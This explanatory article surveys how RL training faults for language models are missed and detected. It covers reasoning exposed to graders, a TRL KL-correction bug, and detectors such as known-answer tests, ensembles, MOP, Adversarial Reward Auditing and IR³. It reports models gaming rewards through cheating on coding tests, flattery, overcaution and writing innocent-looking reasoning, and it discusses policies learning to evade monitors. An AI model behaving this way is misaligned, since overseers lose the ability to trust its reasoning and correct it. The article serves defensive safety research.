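Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward also depends on this reasoning, training may teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does. Developers who want to rely on this check therefore try to keep the reasoning hidden from whatever calculates the reward.

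Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the reward code more than once. It disclosed the largest case in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety group Redwood Research. A technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward code in about 8% of training episodes. The error went unnoticed long enough to affect two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

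An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The exposure in Claude Opus 4 seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to hide the reasoning at all.

The usual curves are unlikely to catch such an error. A grader that reads too much still returns a score, and the policy still learns to raise it. If the exposure changed the model's reasoning enough to add 1 nat of KL in the affected 8% of episodes, the average would rise by only 0.08 nats.

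Redwood Research doesn't explain how Anthropic discovered the errors, but estimates that someone who read 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger one. A reader who knew what to look for would miss that error, which affected 8% of episodes, in only about one of every 4,000 random samples of 100. The same reader would miss the smaller error, which affected 0.01% of episodes, 99% of the time.

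Anthropic made further disclosures in its August 2026 report. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists topics from it, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and more reasoning exposed to grading.

### The KL correction in TRL

A bug in the training code can also distort the KL penalty while leaving the reward correct. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes one in how TRL's GRPO trainer applied DeepSeek's correction for outdated samples. The correction multiplies each token's KL term by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. When users chose to calculate such ratios for whole sequences, TRL multiplied every token's KL term by one average instead of the token's own ratio. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published formula.

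Bajaj argues that loss fell, reward rose and benchmark scores looked plausible while the gradients were wrong throughout, and that no measurement made during training could have exposed the error. But the case study includes no logged run. Bajaj says the number of affected runs is unknown and predicts from the code that their curves "would show no anomaly".

The prediction is partly right. If the program takes one update per batch, the current policy and the sampling policy are the same when it computes the update. Every ratio and their average then equal 1, so the fault doesn't change the logged loss or KL at that step. It still changes the gradient, because the ratio depends on the weights.

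In an example response of 100 tokens, the policy makes one token e⁶ (about 400) times as likely as the reference does and gives the other 99 the same probabilities as the reference. The k3 estimate is about 5.0 for that token and zero for the others. The table shows how strongly the KL term pushes down the log probability of each token, before multiplying by β.

| | Drifted token | Each other token |
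|---|---|---|
| Token's own ratio (correct) | 6.0 | 0 |
| Sequence average (faulty) | 1.05 | 0.05 |

The correct version pushes the drifted token down nearly six times as hard as the faulty version, which spreads most of that push over tokens that haven't drifted. A run with this fault would probably reach a higher KL than a correct run with the same β, but a team wouldn't notice without the correct run to compare it with.

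Other parts of Bajaj's account are weaker. In a healthy TRL run, the loss normally starts at zero and rises as the policy drifts, rather than falling. The forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* explains that, with the default of one update per batch, the advantages cancel out and the logged loss is β times the KL. Bajaj also puts the reference policy's probability in the denominator of the ratio, but DeepSeek's correction uses the probability from the policy that sampled the token.

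The fault could corrupt only runs that combined sequence-level ratios, a non-zero β and the KL correction, so the claim that it corrupted any run with sequence-level ratios is also too broad. That combination may have been unusual, since β is zero both by default in TRL and in Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO, the GRPO variant that uses sequence-level ratios.

Bajaj calls a fault *structural* if nothing computed from the available signals could reveal it, and *incidental* if a suitable check exists but nobody has installed it. The paper classifies the TRL fault as structural, but its summary table lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it, and the program has those ratios in memory. The fault therefore looks more like an incidental one by Bajaj's definitions, although whoever wrote the audit would still need to know what the ratios should be.

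In a related fault, Liger-Kernel, a library of memory-saving training code, silently ignored TRL's correction for differences between the vLLM inference engine and the training program. *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss* (yukiu00, 2026) reports that this made the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's overall size, about 100 times larger than in TRL's own code. The fault showed up in a standard metric, and it was easy to recognise because there was a second implementation of the same calculation to compare against.

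### Stopping learning and redirecting it

Put side by side, the cases suggest a pattern.

| Fault | Effect on learning | Reward and KL curves | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision mismatch, MiniMax-M1 | stopped it | reward stalled, by the team's account | stalled reward, then comparing token probabilities |
| Code marks, StackLLaMA | redirected it abruptly | reward jumped, by the team's account | reward jumps, then reading responses |
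| User ratings and other changes, GPT-4o | redirected it | unpublished | testers' impressions, then public use |
| Exposed reasoning, Anthropic | may have redirected it | unpublished | not explained by Redwood Research |
| KL correction, TRL | weakened the penalty | normal, by Bajaj's reasoning | comparison with a published formula |

The curves tend to show faults that stop or destabilise learning and miss faults that direct it toward the wrong goal. The optimiser works by raising the reward, so anything that stops it from working also stops the reward from rising. When the reward itself is wrong, the optimiser still works and the curve goes up. OpenAI's 2019 sign error was a fault of this kind, and researchers discovered it only after the run had finished.

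StackLLaMA is an exception to the pattern, probably because of how quickly the exploit spread. Suppose an exploit earns 2 extra points per response and spreads from 1% of responses to 90%. The mean reward rises by about 1.8 points. If this happens over 50 steps, the jump is easy to notice. Over 5,000 steps, the rise averages less than 0.0004 points per step, which looks like ordinary learning.

MiniMax ran into a slower version of the problem with reward models that favoured long answers. Tests before training often failed to prevent it, so the team began tracking whether responses were getting longer without any gain in task success. When that happens, they recalibrate the reward model. The reward alone would not show the problem, because it would rise whether or not task success improved.

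The curves can also miss faults that only slow learning, because reward can still rise. MiniMax found that the clipping step in GRPO was discarding rare but useful tokens such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. The problem was especially severe in M1, which has a less conventional design. The engineers saw how much learning had been slowed only when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a method that kept those tokens. That method matched the score of DAPO, a GRPO variant, on a mathematics competition in half as many steps.

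None of the accounts of the cases in the table credit the KL curve with revealing the problem, although a reading far below zero can expose faulty sampling settings. One reason is that many recent runs don't have a KL curve. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, and the newer restraints for models that use tools mostly limit drift from the policy that generated the samples rather than from the reference model.

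### Cases that nobody publishes

A handful of published cases can't show how often the curves catch faults. Internal records can mislead too, because they include only the faults teams found. If stalling and redirecting faults were equally common, but teams found 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, their records would contain nine stalling faults for every redirecting one. Redirecting faults would look rarer than they are, because the curves missed most of them.

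Publication also adds a bias, probably in the other direction. An engineer who sees a flat reward and fixes a typing error that afternoon has no reason to write about it, so the reward curve's most routine successes go unrecorded. MiniMax's mismatch was worth describing because its cause was surprising. Failures get attention when they reach the public, as GPT-4o's did, or when a company chooses to disclose them. Anthropic appears here several times partly because it has published detailed risk reports, and a company that disclosed nothing would not appear.

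Larger collections have the same limit. Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 verifiable public failures of deployed AI systems as silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The figure leaves out failures that nobody has found.

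## Which added measurements reveal what the curves miss?

Teams can routinely run the kinds of checks during training that exposed faults in real runs. The simplest needs only a few hand-written examples, and the most elaborate requires training extra networks.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test scores responses whose quality is already known. For example, if the reward won't rise during a run on a sentiment task, Hugging Face suggests checking whether clearly positive and clearly negative examples get different rewards.

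The test is even more useful before training starts. Suppose a team writes 20 pairs, each with a plainly good and a bad response to the same prompt, and counts how often the good one scores higher. A reward model that ranks 95% of such pairs correctly should get about 19 right, while the same model with its sign reversed should get about 1. If errors are independent, the correct model would get half or more of the pairs wrong about once in 90 million tries. Unlike the starting level of the reward curve, this count doesn't depend on the reward's zero point or on the policy's accuracy.

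The scores have to pass through the same code that training uses. A sign error can occur in the reward model's output, in the rescaling or in the advantage, and calling the reward model directly would catch only the first. The team can instead feed each pair to the training program as if the policy had just written it, then read the advantages. In GRPO, a group of one good and one bad response should get advantages of +1 and −1. The team can also check the sign of the loss by making one small update to a copy of the policy, using two responses of equal length, and confirming that the good one becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

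The pairs shouldn't come from the preference dataset, because swapped columns there would affect the test too.

A known-answer test can also check the KL code, using made-up log probabilities whose correct penalty is easy to work out by hand. A response with one drifted token and 99 unchanged ones would have exposed the TRL fault described earlier, because the correct code doesn't push on the unchanged tokens.

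Testing a verifier on responses already known to be right or wrong gives an estimate of its Youden index J. A handful of responses can reveal a complete inversion, but a slight one takes many more to detect. If the verifier passes 50% of right responses and 60% of wrong ones, its J is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and distinguishing that from zero with 95% confidence takes about 190 responses of each kind.

Scoring 40 short responses takes almost no compute compared with a training batch, so a team can repeat the test throughout a run. This would catch a fault introduced midway, for example when someone changes the code or retrains the reward model. But if the reward model is frozen and the code stays the same, the fixed responses get the same scores at every step, whatever the policy has learned. The test is therefore of little use for detecting overoptimization. In the earlier example with answer length,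 the reward model was accurate on any answer that people would have thought to include in the test.

Wang and colleagues describe a variant by Shihab and colleagues, called Evaluator Stress Tests, that uses the policy's current responses. The tests change either the formatting or the content of these responses and compare how much the score moves. If formatting changes move the score more than content changes do, the policy's recent gains in reward are suspect.

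### An independent judge

An independent judge, such as a held-out reward model, a language model or a group of people, can show whether quality rises along with the reward. It rates the policy's responses without influencing training. Hugging Face checked TRL's PPO code this way on a summarisation task. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning.

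*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, reports a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and evaluation diverge like this, Verma first looks at the separate components of the reward and audits the model's behaviour. Plotting the components separately takes almost no effort, and it would have exposed the problem in the made-up example of frank and flattering answers.

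The evaluation needs enough samples to give a reliable ranking. Verma also describes a comparison whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500. Human comparisons are also unreliable in small samples, and they cost more. Each checkpoint needs about 750 comparisons for the difference between a 55% and a 60% win rate to exceed its 95% margin of error.

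A judge also becomes less independent once a team acts on its ratings. Wang and colleagues warn that any metric used to stop or steer training comes under optimisation pressure. Even using the ratings only to choose a checkpoint has some effect. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each answers a different set of 500 questions, chance alone will make the highest-rated one look about 4 points better than it is. Retesting that checkpoint on new questions removes this exaggeration, but not any errors in the judge's ratings.

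A held-out reward model can share errors with the one used in training. Suppose again that quality and error contribute equally to the score, and that half of the error's variance comes from quirks in the preference data that any model trained on it would learn. If training raises the score by 4 points, 2 are real improvement, 1 is shared error and 1 is error specific to the reward model used in training. A held-out model trained on the same data would show a rise of 3 points. The 1-point gap between the two scores reveals a problem but reflects only half of the 2 points of error.

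### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with three such ensembles from Coste and colleagues (2023). One averages the scores, one uses the lowest, and one lowers the score when the models disagree. Disagreement can also serve as a warning, because when the models score a response very differently, at least one of them must be wrong.

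Ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023). *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B trained with PPO. When a user disagreed with a correct answer, the model abandoned it 34.1% of the time before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training on one reward model and 49.8% after training on the average of several. Cheating on coding tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% with one reward model and to 40.6% with the ensemble.

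Beigi and colleagues explain that disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal exploits based on biases that all the models learned from the same data. Averaging their scores has the same weakness. In the example above, adding more models shrinks the error specific to each one towards zero but doesn't reduce the shared half. Scoring also takes more compute with every model added.

### Outliers inside the reward model

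A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. These numbers contain information that the score leaves out, and Miao and colleagues use them to look for unusual responses. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response to 128 or 256 numbers, and its training penalises information that doesn't help predict people's preferences.

Their outlier index, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), works like this:

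1. Run responses from the model before reinforcement learning through InfoRM, and record the mean and covariance of the compressed numbers.
2. For each response from the policy, measure its distance from that mean, scaling each direction by how much the earlier responses varied along it. This is the *Mahalanobis distance*.
3. Flag the response if fewer than 1% of normally distributed points would lie that far out.
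4. Plot the share of responses flagged.

With 128 numbers, the squared distance of an ordinary response averages 128 and the cut-off is about 168, so a response is flagged if it lies more than about 15% farther from the mean than usual.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were very repetitive, overcautious or off topic. The hacked responses lay much farther out than normal ones. In runs with a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low at first, then rose sharply. On two datasets, stopping a Llama2-7B run when the MOP rose gave a better win rate than training to the end or using a KL penalty.

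The evidence is mainly visual, so it is hard to estimate how often the index would raise a false alarm. The index also works only with InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model were not reliably hacked responses. A team therefore can't add it to an existing set-up. GPT-4's criteria describe fairly conspicuous faults and don't include flattery.

Like KL, the index also doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. If the numbers are normally distributed and a policy moves three standard deviations along one of the 128 directions, the share of responses flagged rises only from 1% to about 4%. At ten standard deviations, nearly every response is flagged. So a high MOP is a good reason to read the responses, but a low one doesn't rule out an inverted reward.

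### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues train a separate detector. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model, while a small network called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuine rather than an exploit. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so training keeps giving the Auditor new exploits to learn from.

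The Auditor's examples of genuine responses are ones that people preferred, checked against a separate measure of quality. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction.

They then tested three detectors on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with reward scores above 0.85. The table gives each detector's average rating.

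| Detector | Genuine responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's own score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The two groups have nearly equal values in the first row because of how the researchers chose the responses. This still represents the case that matters, where an exploit has already earned a high score. The Auditor separated the two groups best.

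The Auditor's average AUC was 0.82. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. Auditors trained on either flattery or padded answers also worked fairly well on the other, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on coding tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62, so the method is less dependable for kinds of exploit the Hacker never found.

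Beigi and colleagues also report that the Auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of responses. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85 in every domain, so the error rates and the reported AUCs must come from different tests, and the lower AUC is safer to rely on.

Even at the better error rates, the Auditor would raise many false alarms when an exploit is rare. If 1% of 10,000 responses are exploits and both error rates are 5%, it flags 95 exploits and 495 genuine responses. The Auditor is more useful for tracking an exploit that spreads. Late in training, 26% to 42% of the policy's responses fell in the region that the Auditor marks as exploits, depending on the task.

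The method requires access to the reward model's internals and a second reinforcement learning run for the Hacker. Wang and colleagues rate its overhead as medium, compared with low for tracking KL. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss faults in the preference data itself. They also used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspected exploits, which made all three kinds less common. A team that does this needs another monitor, because training then rewards the policy for evading the Auditor.

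### Reconstructing the reward after training

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from much the same group, examines what a finished model has learned to optimise. Its method doesn't need the original reward model or any training logs. It trains a new network to identify which of five responses to a prompt came from the trained model, when the other four came from the model before reinforcement learning. The network's score reconstructs a reward that could have caused the change in behaviour.

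In theory, this score equals log(π/ρ), the log ratio that KL averages, plus a constant for each prompt. IR³ can therefore be seen as breaking the KL figure into parts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses the internal numbers as a combination of a few recognisable features. It then calculates how much each feature adds to the reconstructed reward.

The researchers find the suspicious features by comparing each feature's contribution on known hacked responses with its usual contribution. In a model that had become overcautious, these features included stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The table gives the AUC for telling hacked responses from others.

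| Kind of hacking | IR³ | Original reward score | Simple rule, such as length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overoptimization | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Overlong answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Measuring length alone detected overlong answers fairly well, so a team that already knows which exploit to expect may not need a method as complicated as IR³. IR³ works only after training, when the compute has already been used. It also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, which makes it poorly suited to discovering kinds of hacking that nobody has thought of. The standard set-up uses 50,000 pairs of responses.

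All three studies compare their methods with a KL penalty, but none compares them with KL as a detector. They give good reasons to expect internal signals to be more specific than KL, but they don't directly measure how much better those signals are.

### Reading samples

TRL's PPO trainer periodically logs a table of prompts, responses and scores. The default setting of 10 would produce at most about ten tables during a run of a million responses, such as TRL's own benchmark. Hugging Face advises users to inspect the text because bugs in the prompt or post-processing, and settings that cut responses off too early, are hard to see in metrics but obvious in the text.

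Reading is good at finding common faults and poor at finding rare ones. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the behaviour appears | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Reading 3,000 responses at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours, but reading only 100 gives a less than 10% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses. These figures assume that the reader always recognises the problem. Someone who notices it half the time needs twice as many samples for the same chance of catching it, and no number is enough if the training prompts never trigger the behaviour.

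Reading the highest-scoring responses first can reduce the number that need to be read. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses and always scores in the top 1%, it makes up a tenth of that group, and 29 samples from the group give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, 303 of the 305 responses that scored above 0.85 were exploits, so anyone who knew what cheating looked like would have found the problem by reading a few of them. This method doesn't help with harmful behaviour that earns an ordinary score, so some of the sample should still be chosen at random.

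A language model can do much of the work of reading training logs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches the logs for the point where hacking began. The researchers had planted known biases in the AI judge that supplied the reward, so they could compare the agent's answer with the true onset. The agent did better at this task than general coding agents, though most of the analysis used a single model, Qwen3-4B.

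Whoever does the reading needs the authority to stop the run, as in OpenAI's suggestion of an Andon cord.

### Matching measurements to faults

The table compares measurements a team can use during training. Most entries are inferences from how each measurement works, because no study has tested them all on the same faults.

| Fault | Known-answer test | Independent judge | MOP or Auditor | Reading 100 random samples |
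|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted reward model | yes, before training | yes, once quality falls | unreliable | yes, if the text is plainly bad |
| Slightly inverted verifier | yes, with about 190 right and 190 wrong responses | yes, as accuracy falls | not applicable | only if the reader can mark the answers |
| Exploit in most responses | only if the test includes it | yes, unless the judge has the same bias | often | yes, if the reader recognises it |
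| Exploit in 1 response in 1,000 | only if the test includes it | unlikely | unlikely, because false alarms dominate | about a 10% chance |
| Gradual overoptimization | no | yes, with enough comparisons | sometimes | unreliable |
| Error in the KL code | yes, with made-up log probabilities | only if quality suffers | only if the policy drifts far | only if the text breaks down |
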